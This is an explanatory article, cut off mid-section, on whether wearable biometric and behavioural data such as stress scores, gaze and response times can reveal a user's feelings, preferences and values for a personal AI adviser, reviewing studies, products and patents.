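# Biometric and behavioural data in AI models of a user's values and decisions

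## What is a personal AI adviser, and what could it learn from a user's body and behaviour?

A personal AI adviser is an AI system that helps a user make decisions according to their own values. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it keeps a user model, a lasting representation of the user's states, preferences and values, and bases its advice on that model. Philosophers have mostly discussed such systems as aids to moral decisions, under names such as "artificial ethics assistants". The same design would also help someone choose between two careers or arrange care for a parent.

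An adviser can build its user model from testimony, meaning what users say about themselves in conversation, interviews or questionnaires. It can also use measurements. Phones, watches, earbuds and glasses record heart rate, movement, voice and location in daily life, and laboratory equipment can also record skin conductance, gaze and brain activity. Biometric data, in the broad sense, is data that a sensor takes from a person's body or bodily behaviour, though statutes define the term differently. People already give some of this data to AI assistants for help with their health. It is much less clear that an assistant could learn what its user values from the same data.

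### An adviser with two models of its user

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang describes how a personal adviser might work. He gives three reasons to prefer one to a generic adviser, which follows a fixed creed such as utilitarianism, Calvinism or Stoicism. First, a person has little reason to pick a utilitarian adviser unless she already leans towards utilitarianism. Second, hard decisions are specific to the person making them, and general remarks on autonomy and beneficence give little help to someone deciding about a dying parent's care. Third, people's values change over their lives, while a generic adviser keeps the same creed.

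Lang imagines the personal adviser as a commercial product that people choose to use. It starts as an ordinary language model, like those behind ChatGPT, and then collects information about its user. It may interview them or give them long questionnaires on their beliefs, values and personal history. It may also gather their social media activity, searches, purchases and biometric data from smart devices. Lang points to psychiatric research on "digital phenotypes", in which researchers try to infer psychological states and traits from phone and fitness-tracker data.

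From this information the adviser forms two models: a digital duplicate, which represents the user at present, and a model of the user's aspirational self, the person she wants to become. Both can be revised, because people's aims shift, sometimes so gradually that they do not notice. When the user asks a question, the adviser compares the two models and gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them. Its advice amounts to a prediction of what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, not a judgement about what is right as such.

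In Lang's example, a homestay host offers a guest a meat dish, and the guest asks the adviser whether to eat it. Suppose she gave up meat years ago, started eating it again, and now wants to stop. Her digital duplicate is then a lapsed vegetarian. If her aspirational self is a strict vegetarian, the adviser will probably help her decline politely. If she only aspires to think more carefully about what she eats, accepting a generous host's food may fit her aim quite well. The advice therefore depends on details of the aspirational model that she may never have spelled out. She may also reject the model when she hears it. Lang uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the question of whether the adviser should then keep to her earlier values or follow her present ones.

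Lang favours building the models from both testimony and measured data. Users may be insincere about themselves, or may not know themselves well. The guest may tell her adviser in good faith that she rarely eats meat, while her grocery receipts show that she buys it every week. Measured data leaves out much of a person's life, and somebody has to interpret what it does contain. The guest may have bought the meat for her family, for example. Lang adds that even a complete biometric record would make testimony redundant only if it captured everything in the mind, and he declines to rely on such a contentious assumption.

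This is a reasonable case for the design, but Lang tested no sensors. He notes that his paper deals mainly with user testimony, and he leaves the use of biometric data in the two models to further work. He also leaves it to future trials to find out which methods capture a person's values best. Combining the sources is also difficult. Two sources can correct each other when they bear on the same fact, as when a sleep tracker and its wearer disagree about last night. But no instrument measures whether the guest thinks it wrong to eat animals, so an adviser would have to infer that from what instruments do measure.

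### What the sensors measure

A physiological signal is a measurement of the body, such as heart rate or pupil size. A behavioural signal is a non-textual record of what a person does, such as where she looks, how long she takes to answer or which apps she opens. Some sensors supply both. For example, an eye-tracking camera records gaze direction and pupil size. The rates in the table are typical of current equipment, but devices vary a good deal.

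| Signal | What the sensor physically measures | How often | Which device carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, and heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) | Light reflected from the skin, which changes as each beat pushes blood through it | Tens of readings a second while the sensor is on; many watches switch it on at intervals | Watch, ring, some earbuds |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny electric current crosses the skin, which rises with sweat | Several readings a second | Research wristband, finger electrodes, a few consumer watches |
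| Gaze, pupil size, blinks | Infrared images of the eye | 30 to 120 images a second in wearables, 1,000 or more in some laboratories | Headset, some smart glasses, desk-mounted tracker |
| Voice | Changes in air pressure at a microphone | About 16,000 readings a second | Phone, earbuds, glasses, recording wristband, home speaker |
| Electrical brain activity (EEG) | Voltage differences between points on the scalp | Hundreds of readings a second | Headband or electrode cap |
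| Blood flow in the brain (fMRI) | Magnetic changes that follow blood oxygen | One image every second or two | Hospital or laboratory scanner |
| Movement | Acceleration and rotation | Tens of readings a second | Watch, phone |
| Location | Timing of satellite signals; nearby wireless networks | Every few seconds to every few minutes | Phone, some watches |
| Device use | Taps, cursor movements, response times, app openings | At each event | Phone, computer |

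An AI assistant usually receives a summary of these signals rather than the raw data. A watch estimates pulse from reflected light, and an app estimates hours of sleep from pulse and movement, before any language model gets the result. Each step uses an algorithm that can err, so some of the interpretation that Lang worries about happens before the adviser starts its own. The signals also change much faster than values do. A pulse changes within seconds, while a commitment to vegetarianism may last for decades, so an adviser would have to look for evidence of the commitment in patterns over months.

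### From a pulse to a value

Suppose the guest's watch shows her pulse rising as the dish arrives. The wine, the hot kitchen or the stairs she has just climbed could have caused the rise, and the pulse reading alone does not show which did.

Identifying an emotion from the rise in the guest's pulse requires a further inference. Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise emotion, often describe feelings by their arousal (how activated a person is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels). A fast pulse is mainly evidence of arousal. The guest might be delighted by the smell, disgusted by it, or embarrassed at the thought of refusing. Disgust and embarrassment are both unpleasant, so even a correct reading of valence would not show whether she is bothered by the meat or by the thought of refusing her host.

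A preference is a ranking of options at a given moment, whether or not the person endorses it on reflection. If the guest's eyes keep returning to the meat and she hesitates before reaching for the rice, she may want the meat more than the rice tonight. Designers of recommender systems, the software that selects posts and products for people, use this kind of evidence too. They call it implicit feedback, meaning signals that users give without intending to rate anything.

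What she wants tonight may still conflict with a considered value, which is something a person thinks is worth pursuing and still endorses after informed reflection under good conditions. She may crave the meat but believe, on reflection, that she ought not to eat animals. She may also believe that a guest should honour a host's generosity. Two considered values then conflict, and her craving has little bearing on that conflict. Her aspirational self is some guide to these values but is not identical to them. She might drop parts of it on reflection, since people's pictures of who they want to be can, as Lang grants, be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory.

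An adviser can skip some of these stages. Years of receipts for vegetarian groceries are evidence about the guest's values, and an adviser can use them without reading her emotions. But people also avoid meat for their health, to save money or because a partner does the cooking, and the receipts fit those explanations equally well.

The adviser needs a ground truth for any of these routes, meaning a measure to score its inferences against. Developers can check a watch's pulse reading against an electrode chest strap, but they usually check an inferred emotion or value against the person's own report. An adviser that uses measured data therefore still depends on self-reports, because developers need them to find out whether the measurements mean what they think they mean.

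### Products, prototypes and a patent application

The AI assistants that read body data in late 2026 mostly help with health. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a waiting list in January. Users who connected Apple Health gave the assistant access to their movement, sleep and activity patterns, as MacRumors reported in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026). In July the company began a general release in the United States. Its announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), presents the feature as a way for users to understand their health and track changes in it. The feature can compare test results over time and relate health data to daily routines. Samaa TV's *OpenAI brings Apple Health, medical records into ChatGPT* reports that it does not automatically turn connected health records into memories, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations.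 A model of the user would require a lasting store of this kind.

Other products record what their users say. *AI devices that see, listen and record* describes how the CNN reporter Lisa Eadicicco spent several months in 2026 trying Amazon's Bee wristband and Plaud's clip-on recorder, which capture conversations, and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which also have a camera. At a board game night she mentioned that she would move to a new apartment in the autumn. The Bee app later reminded her to book movers, which she found useful. It then told her that her words suggested anxiety about "stability" and her "sense of home", and proposed that she photograph a favourite corner of her current apartment.

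Eadicicco had felt no such anxiety. Amazon replied that Bee's insights can be less precise early on, when it has little context, and that users can mark an insight as inaccurate. Of the products on sale, Bee came closest to making a statement about a user's values, since a person may care deeply about a sense of home. But it used her words rather than data from her body, and it got her feelings wrong. Amazon's remedy also relies on what users report about themselves.

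Meta plans to test a pendant that would record conversations all day and build a searchable memory from them, according to an internal memo first reported by The Information (The Bridge Chronicle, *Meta Is Building an AI Pendant That Listens to Your Day*).

Karim Alghoul and colleagues at the University of Ottawa have gone further in joining body data to conversation. They built UbiMyTherapist, a prototype that estimates a user's emotional state from heart rate variability, tone of voice and written text. A language model then uses the estimate to write a reply in the style of a therapist. The system keeps a "digital twin" of the user, which combines medical history, including diagnoses and medications, with a database of clinical psychology and live emotional data, according to the university's article *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*. The twin's contents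 differ from those of Lang's similarly named digital duplicate, and the article mentions no part of the twin that represents the person the user wants to become.

The thesis behind the project, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, reports a new dataset of wearable recordings from 31 people, with self-reports and labels for arousal, valence and relaxation. In a pilot, 24 participants compared four systems: plain GPT-4o (an OpenAI language model from 2024), GPT-4o with tailored instructions, GPT-4o with a library of psychological texts to consult, and the full prototype. Participants found that combining the library with user context and a history of emotional states improved empathy and personalisation. The full prototype drew on the user's background as well as on emotional data, so the comparison does not isolate what the emotional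 data contributed. This makes the result weaker than Alghoul's claim to the university that it confirmed the worth of real-time emotional context.

The pilot also did not test the feature that drew the most attention, live interventions set off by a smartwatch, which are still only planned. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, presents the prototype as an answer to a common limit of mental health chatbots, which is that the user has to reach out first. But according to Clubic's *Attention aux chatbots qui jouent les psys*, the 24 participants used the reactive mode, in which the user opens the conversation.

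Other research prototypes deal only with stress. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) is a longitudinal field study of a stress-management chatbot that uses wearable data. Another prototype, EmBot, starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. The experts who reviewed it in *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) wanted it to take account of location, activity and sleep as well. One suggested that the chatbot should tell users what had prompted the conversation, such as a rise in heart rate.

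The most extensive design is so far only a patent application. In December 2025 Meta applied for a US patent on a system that would record a user's speech through the day and estimate emotion from the words and the manner of speaking. The application became public on 2 July 2026, and 404 Media covered it in *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) calls it a granted patent, but The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as application US 2026/0182881, a number in the form the US patent office gives to applications. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company often files patents on concepts that "may or may not be implemented". The Irish Times's *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have also filed patents on tracking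 expressions or emotions.

Amazon sold a simpler device of this kind, the Halo wearable, from 2020 until it discontinued the line in 2023. Halo used the pitch and pace of a user's voice to judge how they came across to others. The Hacker News reports that Meta's design covers far more than the voice. It can take in pupil size, blink rate and eye moisture, as well as the posts a user views, their screen time and how fast they switch between apps. It would record each reading with the time, place and activity, and with the words that prompted it, such as the harsh words behind a reading of anger. The application also describes a workout coach that eases off when the user seems discouraged.

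None of Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and the Ottawa group presents its system as a model of what the user values. Meta comes near the subject with a sample summary in which the user reads that she sighs most before bed, is happiest with friends and has expressed more gratitude this month. She might infer something about her own values from that and decide to see her friends more often. The patent claims themselves, though, concern emotional analysis. Such a log could show that the lapsed vegetarian laughed through every dinner at which she ate meat, but not whether she still thinks she ought not to have eaten it.

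## How well can sensors tell what a person is feeling?

An AI adviser would have to work out what the dinner guest was feeling before it could learn anything about her values from her pulse. Many smartwatches already attempt a simple version of this by converting the pulse into a "stress" score. Researchers have compared smartwatch readings with wearers' own reports and found modest agreement about sleep, weak agreement about tiredness and hardly any about stress.

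### From reflected light to the word "stressed"

A watch reads the pulse from reflected light, which gives a good heart rate when the wearer keeps still. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes* cites tests in which resting heart rates from several devices matched those from electrocardiography (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Measurement is harder in daily life, because a loose strap or a moving arm spoils the signal and a watch records nothing while it charges. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* lists all three as likely reasons for gaps in its data.

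The watch then has to time each beat. At 60 beats a minute, one gap between beats may last 0.95 seconds and the next 1.04. An ECG shows a sharp spike at every beat, but the optical pulse is a rounded wave, so a watch times beats less precisely. The errors hardly affect heart rate, because they average out over a minute, but they do affect heart rate variability. If the true gaps vary with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 40 milliseconds, and the watch misplaces each beat by a random error of 20 milliseconds, each gap contains two errors, one from the beat at each end. The measured standard deviation is then √(40² + 20² + 20²), or about 49 milliseconds, which overstates the variation by more than a fifth.

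Heart rate variability partly reflects the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which runs the organs without conscious control. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort, and the parasympathetic branch governs rest and digestion. Variability tends to be high at rest and to drop as parasympathetic influence weakens. A chest-worn ECG measures it more accurately than a wristband, as *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* acknowledges, but even a perfect measurement would not show why variability had dropped.

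Researchers often use Garmin watches, on which software from Firstbeat Technologies converts heart rate variability into a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. The software gives no score while the wearer is moving, to avoid mistaking exertion for stress, but posture and time of day may still affect the result, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. It also adjusts to the wearer's usual range. Garmin therefore advises people to wear the watch at night, when stress is typically lowest, as Gizmodo's *New study finds smartwatches aren't that good at measuring stress* reports.

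Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) note in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* that the published description of Garmin's stress formula lacks the detail needed to reproduce it. When they plotted their own raw scores, they found a cut-off at 25, the top of the range that Garmin counts as rest, and about 57% of all scores fell at or below it. They speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

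Garmin describes a stress score of 26 to 50 as low, 51 to 75 as medium and anything higher as high. These labels add no new measurement. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) tested how well the score reflects stress. They put a Garmin watch and an ECG chest strap on 60 people, who alternated between rest and mentally stressful tasks. The Garmin score differed between the tasks and rest, and it correlated with heart rate and some of the heart rate variability measures from the strap. However, it barely predicted how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone predicted this better. In that laboratory, at least, the extra processing used to turn heart rate into a score did not improve the watch's ability to tell how stressed people felt.

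### A three-month comparison with students' own reports

Siepe and his colleagues at Marburg and Leiden ran a much larger test outside the laboratory. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered a short survey on their phones four times a day. The researchers left out anyone with less than a quarter of the data, which left 781 students for tiredness and somewhat fewer for stress and sleep. They compared each answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the watch's readings from the half hour around it, or from the night before for sleep. The "body battery" in the table is Garmin's estimate of the wearer's remaining energy.

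| State | What students rated | What the watch estimated | Students | Change in the watch's figure per point on the students' scale | Standardised association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 730 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "I feel tired right now" | Body battery, 0 to 100 | 781 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep | "Last night, I slept well" | Hours asleep | 709 | About 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

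The standardised association gives the expected change in the watch's figure, in standard deviations, when a student's answer rises by one standard deviation. A value of 0 means no linear relation. The figures come from a statistical model that compares students with themselves. In simplified form, for stress:

score = a + (b + uᵢ) × (today's answer − the student's average answer) + c × (the student's average answer) + time of day + vᵢ + error

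Here b is the average effect of feeling more stressed than usual, uᵢ is how much student i's effect differs from that average, and vᵢ allows for students whose scores are generally high or low. Comparing students with themselves matters because one student may rate a feeling 3 that another would rate 5.

For stress, b was 0.49, so a student who went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed, a rise of six points, would on average see her score rise by about three points out of a hundred. Time of day mattered far more, with scores about 19 points higher at midday and about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. Without time of day in the model, the students' answers accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in the score. The researchers repeated the analysis with fifteen combinations of time window and timing, and b stayed between 0.17 and 0.67.

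Some of the study's weaknesses could have hidden a real link. The students reported little stress, averaging 2.4 out of 7, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe mental health problems. A typical student was missing about 40% of their stress scores. Around 80% of the wider sample were women, and the average age was 22.5. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance. The better result for sleep comes from an imperfect comparison between how long students slept and how well they felt they had slept.

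The study drew wide press coverage. Leiden University's *Smartwatch found to be unable to distinguish between stress and excitement* (2025), which summarises an article in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, states that "in a quarter of cases, the watch gave the opposite result". The paper's main text does not give this figure. It reports that the relation was negative for a "substantial amount of individuals", and that the individual slopes had an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 35% of them are below zero.

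The paper also plots an estimate for each student, but the method pulls these estimates towards the average, so a count from the plot would give a lower share. The quarter may have come from such a count. Either way, it would be the share of students with a negative slope, not the share of readings in which the watch contradicted the student. A negative slope means that a student's score tended to fall when she felt more stressed than usual, often by a trivial amount.

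Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, called the correlation for stress "basically zero" in an interview quoted by Gizmodo, and an association of 0.026 supports that description. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* dismissed the headlines about useless smartwatches as "pretty much baseless", which is fair for sleep but not for stress.

### Why arousal is easier to detect than valence

The heart speeds up when the body prepares for effort, whatever the reason. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, Fried gives the example of someone who could be afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused. Some of these states are pleasant and others unpleasant, but all of them can raise the heart rate and lower its variability. A wrist sensor can detect those shared changes. To tell the pleasant states from the unpleasant ones, it would also need to measure something that rises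 in one group and falls in the other.

In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Denise van der Mee and colleagues compared Garmin's "Stress Score" with people's reported moods. For 28 days, 95 healthy students in the Netherlands wore Garmin watches and rated their mood five times a day. As one would expect, scores were lower when the students felt calm or relaxed. They were higher during positive moods of moderate or high intensity. Surprisingly, the score had no association with negative moods, even intense ones. The researchers point out that the score relies on parasympathetic activity, so it may track the absence of relaxation rather than alarm. Healthy students may also have had too few bad moments for a link to show. Either way, anyone who took a high score as a sign of distress would often have misread a student who was in a good mood. The researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect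 and misleading.

Even a combination of many bodily measures, rather than a single score, may not show which emotion a person is feeling. Siegel and colleagues' *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions such as fear, anger and happiness in adults and recorded the responses of the heart, skin and other organs. Many of the measures rose during emotion, but the pattern of changes did not clearly separate one emotion from another, and people's responses varied a good deal within each emotion. The meta-analysis found no distinctive bodily signature that a sensor could use to identify fear, for example.

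This finding does not rule out a system that combines bodily readings with knowledge of the situation. Such a system might guess grief from a fast pulse at a funeral and excitement from the same pulse at a football match. But its guess about whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant would come mostly from knowing the setting.

### Laboratory results and unfamiliar people

Published accuracy figures for stress detection are often above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Dutch students. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. It reviews 134 studies of stress measurement in college students, published from 2020 to 2025. Half of the studies (67) used the same public dataset, WESAD, which holds recordings of 15 graduate students, 12 of them men, during a neutral baseline,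 a stressful task, an amusing one and a meditation. An early benchmark on this dataset identified the stress condition with 93% accuracy, using signals from the chest.

A method that works on these 15 people under these conditions may not work on anyone else. Only four of the 134 studies justified their sample size. Some studies tested their models on people whose recordings were all left out of training. Others used an ordinary split of the data, which can put one person's recordings in both the training and test sets. A model may then score well because it has learned what that person's heart usually does in each task, which doesn't help with a new user.

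Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, using ECG recordings from 127 people. The participants did mental arithmetic, reaction-time tasks and puzzles, and waited to sing in front of others. They also sat, stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. The models had to classify each 30-second stretch of ECG as mental stress or not, in people whose data they had not been trained on.

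The better of the two models reached an AUROC of 0.741. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random stressful stretch above a random unstressful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its specificity, the share of unstressful stretches it correctly identified, was 79% during light activity but only 42% during moderate activity, so it mistook walking and housework for mental stress more often than not. An accelerometer would help, and commercial watches already use one to switch off the stress score during movement, but they then can't show how someone felt while moving.

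In another test, the researchers left one kind of stressful task out of the training data at a time. The models worked adequately on most of the omitted tasks but poorly on the wait before singing, the only task in which participants expected other people to judge them. The guest who wonders how to refuse her host's food is under pressure much more like that of waiting to sing than that of doing the arithmetic.

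Sathyanarayana and colleagues also describe a test in which Thapa and colleagues gave the WESAD signals to large language models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and a medical model. The larger models were no more accurate than the smaller ones, and the language models did worse overall, apparently compared with purpose-built classifiers. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the result is a poor guide to the assistants people now connect to their watches.

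A more capable model would still start from the same ambiguous readings, and often from a summary of them. But it could weigh them against the user's calendar, her location and what she has just said, which a simple classifier cannot do. Very few of the reviewed studies that compared algorithms used such context, so the research on stress detection gives little idea of how much it would help.

### When the watch and the wearer disagree

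Suppose a dinner guest's watch shows high stress, but she says she feels fine. The watch may have misread her pulse. She may be mistaken, or too polite to admit that she is uncomfortable. Or both may be right, because wine and climbing the stairs have raised her heart rate while her mood is good. Researchers must choose among the same explanations when sensor readings and self-reports disagree, and they have no third measure that detects feelings directly.

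Siepe and colleagues accept that self-reports are often the weaker source on well-defined matters, such as how long people sleep and how much they use their phones. People misjudge both, and laboratory equipment or phone logs can reveal the mistake, although logs have errors of their own. "Stress" is less well defined. It covers a bodily response, a feeling and a situation that makes heavy demands, and these do not always occur together. Siepe and colleagues call the distance between the bodily and psychological meanings a "semantic gap". They cite a study of people who had just been vaccinated, whose Garmin heart rate and stress readings rose even when they reported no side effects. The watches had probably detected a real bodily change, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the wearers felt worried.

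Self-reports have faults too. The Dutch students answered a single question about stress, and they may have understood the word differently. Some people have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying their own emotions, and Uendes and colleagues warn that these people's reports may be less reliable. But random error in the two measures cannot explain the whole disagreement. In classical measurement theory, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the watch and the question each had a reliability of only 0.5, an observed association of 0.026 would imply a true one of about 0.05, which is still close to zero. Either one of the measures has a systematic error, or they measure different things.

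Many laboratory studies use the task scheduled at a given time as the ground truth for how a person felt. In the review by Sathyanarayana and colleagues, about 72% of the studies used standard stress tasks, while only about 8% trained their models on self-reports sent by text message. Uendes and colleagues had participants' mood ratings, but they labelled every minute of a puzzle test as mental stress, even if the participant enjoyed puzzles. A model with 93% accuracy on such labels is good at identifying which task a person was doing, which is not quite the same as identifying how she felt.

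The best defence of the watches is that their scores were never measures of feeling. A score can be wrong about mood and still help to predict something else, such as illness or exhaustion, because it contains information that the wearer's own report lacks. Siepe and colleagues make this point and stress that their findings do not show the score to be useless. Fried is less willing to call such data "objective", given the measurement errors and gaps. According to VU Amsterdam, Van der Mee would like a more neutral word than "stress", but she says Dutch does not have one yet.

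The defence works for a fitness product, but it helps a personal adviser much less, because the adviser needs to know what the event was like for its user. If she says that the dinner did not bother her, a raised score is at most a reason to ask again, though telling her the score could itself change her answer. But if she and the watch disagree about how long she slept, the adviser could reasonably trust the watch more.

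### Models fitted to one person

The average association in the Dutch study hides large differences between students. The link was clearly positive for some, and a model fitted to one person could capture whether her score rises or falls under strain. Several studies in the 2026 review support this idea. Among 84 students, Tutunji and colleagues got their best predictions from individual models that added bodily signals to the students' own reports rather than replacing them. Models of the whole group did worse. Parousidou and colleagues found that personalised models did better in the laboratory and worse in daily life, where an adviser would have to work.

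By Siepe and colleagues' figures, a student whose Garmin score tracks her stress more steeply than average, by one standard deviation, would see it rise about 1.8 points for each point on the stress scale. A swing from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would raise her score by about 11 points. Her score already fluctuates with a standard deviation of around 22 points, so even though the watch works unusually well for her, her stress at any given moment would be hard to infer from it. Averages over many days would be more informative if her stress lasted for days. Raw signals or extra sensors might also do better than Garmin's finished score, but Van der Mee told VU Amsterdam that too little is known about how signals such as sweat relate to stress in an individual.

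Fitting a personal model also takes work from the user. The students in the Dutch study could answer up to 352 surveys each, and most of their answers described calm moments, which reveal little about what stress looks like in each student. In a study of 20 people that the review includes, Tazarv and colleagues let the system use context to choose when to ask, and it needed fewer questions. That seems a sensible design for an adviser, since it can ask users how they feel at the moments when the body data is hardest to interpret.

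### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector would have an arithmetic problem. Suppose a watch correctly flags 80% of stressful moments (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 80% of the others (its specificity), and its wearer is stressed 10% of the time. Both 80% figures are invented, and they are generous for a user whose data the model wasn't trained on. At one reading every three minutes, the watch takes about 1,000 readings in three waking days.

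She is stressed during 100 of these readings, and the watch flags 80 of them. She is not stressed during the other 900, but the watch wrongly flags 20% of those, which makes 180 false alerts. Out of 260 alerts in total, 80 are correct. By Bayes' rule:

P(stressed | alert) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

More than two thirds of the alerts are wrong, although the detector is right 80% of the time. Readings without an alert are much more reliable, with 720 of the 740 correct, or about 97%. But a watch that never gave an alert would be correct for 90% of all readings.

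This problem is easy to miss in laboratory studies because they pack a lot of stress into a short session. The tasks that Uendes and colleagues counted as stressful took up 21 of the 48 minutes in their protocol. With stress that common, about 76% of the imaginary watch's alerts would be correct. Their model was weaker than that watch. Its AUROC of 0.741 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 68% each, under the textbook assumptions of bell-shaped scores with equal spread. At a stress rate of 10%, fewer than one in five of its alerts would be correct.

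A designer can raise the threshold for an alert. At a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, slightly more than half of the alerts would be right, but the watch would miss half of the stressful moments. Waiting for several alerts in a row is of limited help because false alerts tend to share a cause. Three strong coffees, for example, can set them off all morning. The adviser could also ask the user to confirm each alert, but at the original threshold that would mean more than 80 questions a day, which may well cause stress.

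## How well do gaze, hesitation and brain activity predict what a person prefers?

Preferences are easier to check than feelings such as stress, at least when people make real choices. A researcher who predicts which of two snacks a person will take can compare the prediction with the person's choice a few seconds later.

These signals have predicted preferences only modestly well so far. In recent experiments, gaze and mouse movements predicted which of two AI-generated answers or images a person preferred about 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EEG was about 81% accurate in a small laboratory study that excluded doubtful cases. Response times can be recorded without a sensor, and psychologists have a well-developed theory of how they relate to preference.

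### Why the time taken to choose carries information

A dinner guest choosing between the meat and the rice will probably choose quickly if she much prefers one, and hesitate if they seem about equal. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about which option she would rather have. A running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for one dish and falls with evidence for the other. She chooses when the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a.

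The total drifts towards the dish she likes better at an average rate v, and v is larger when her preference is stronger. In the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses, the evidence after time t is

E(t) = v × t + B(t)

where B(t) is standard Brownian motion, a random movement whose variance grows by one unit for each unit of time. Two formulas follow:

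P(she chooses the dish she likes better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If she is indifferent, v is 0, she is equally likely to choose either dish, and the mean time is a². The table gives results for invented values, with time in arbitrary units.

| Strength of preference (v) | Barrier (a) | Chance of choosing the preferred dish | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of the times |
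|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

On average, the guest takes twice as long to choose when she is nearly indifferent (first row) as when her preference is strong (second row). A slow choice therefore suggests near-indifference, but the times vary so much that one choice is poor evidence. About three in ten of her nearly indifferent choices would take less than 0.48 units, the average for the strong preference. An adviser would need to time many of her choices before it could infer much about how strong her preference is.

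Response times help most when preferences are strong. In the second and third rows she almost always takes the dish she prefers, so an observer who saw only her choices would need hundreds of them to distinguish the two cases. But her mean decision time falls by almost a third. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product they see. The skips look alike, but a customer may dismiss one product at once and hesitate over another she nearly bought.

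If each choice of one dish counts as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, the average choice divided by the mean decision time equals v/a. In the first row, the average choice is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and dividing it by the mean decision time of 0.99 gives about 0.2, which is the true value.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

Caution can produce the same delay as indifference. The barrier a represents how much evidence a person wants before committing. The cautious guest in the last row of the table has a strong preference, but she takes as long on average as the bolder guest who hardly cares which dish she gets. An observer could tell them apart by watching them choose repeatedly, since the cautious guest almost always takes the same dish, but people seldom face the same important decision ten times.

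The ratio v/a doesn't remove this problem. It can rank one person's options correctly as long as her caution stays the same, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* assumes. But a user is likely to be more careful about a job offer than about lunch. If she takes a week over the job and a second over lunch, her adviser shouldn't conclude that she cares less about which job she gets than about what she eats.

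Distraction can also explain a slow response. A recorded response time includes the time it takes to read the options and press a key, which the model treats as a constant. In the 2024 paper's simulations, the learning system did almost as well when it did not know that constant. That is reassuring for a laboratory task with a steady rhythm, but the extra time can vary much more when a person is chatting with an assistant and may stop to answer the door.

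Some comparisons are also hard to make. A user may need twenty minutes to understand two insurance policies and then strongly prefer one. If the difficulty only delays the start of her decision, the model can count the delay as reading time. If it slows the arrival of evidence, it lowers v, and her answers look like those of someone with a weak preference.

Finally, the speed of a choice depends on how much a person likes the options overall, as well as on the difference between them. People choose faster between two snacks they love than between two they find mediocre, even when the gap in liking is the same. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen call this a magnitude effect in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026). So the guest may hesitate because neither dish appeals to her.

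### Response times in the training of AI systems

Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which scores new answers in the way those people would be likely to judge them. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

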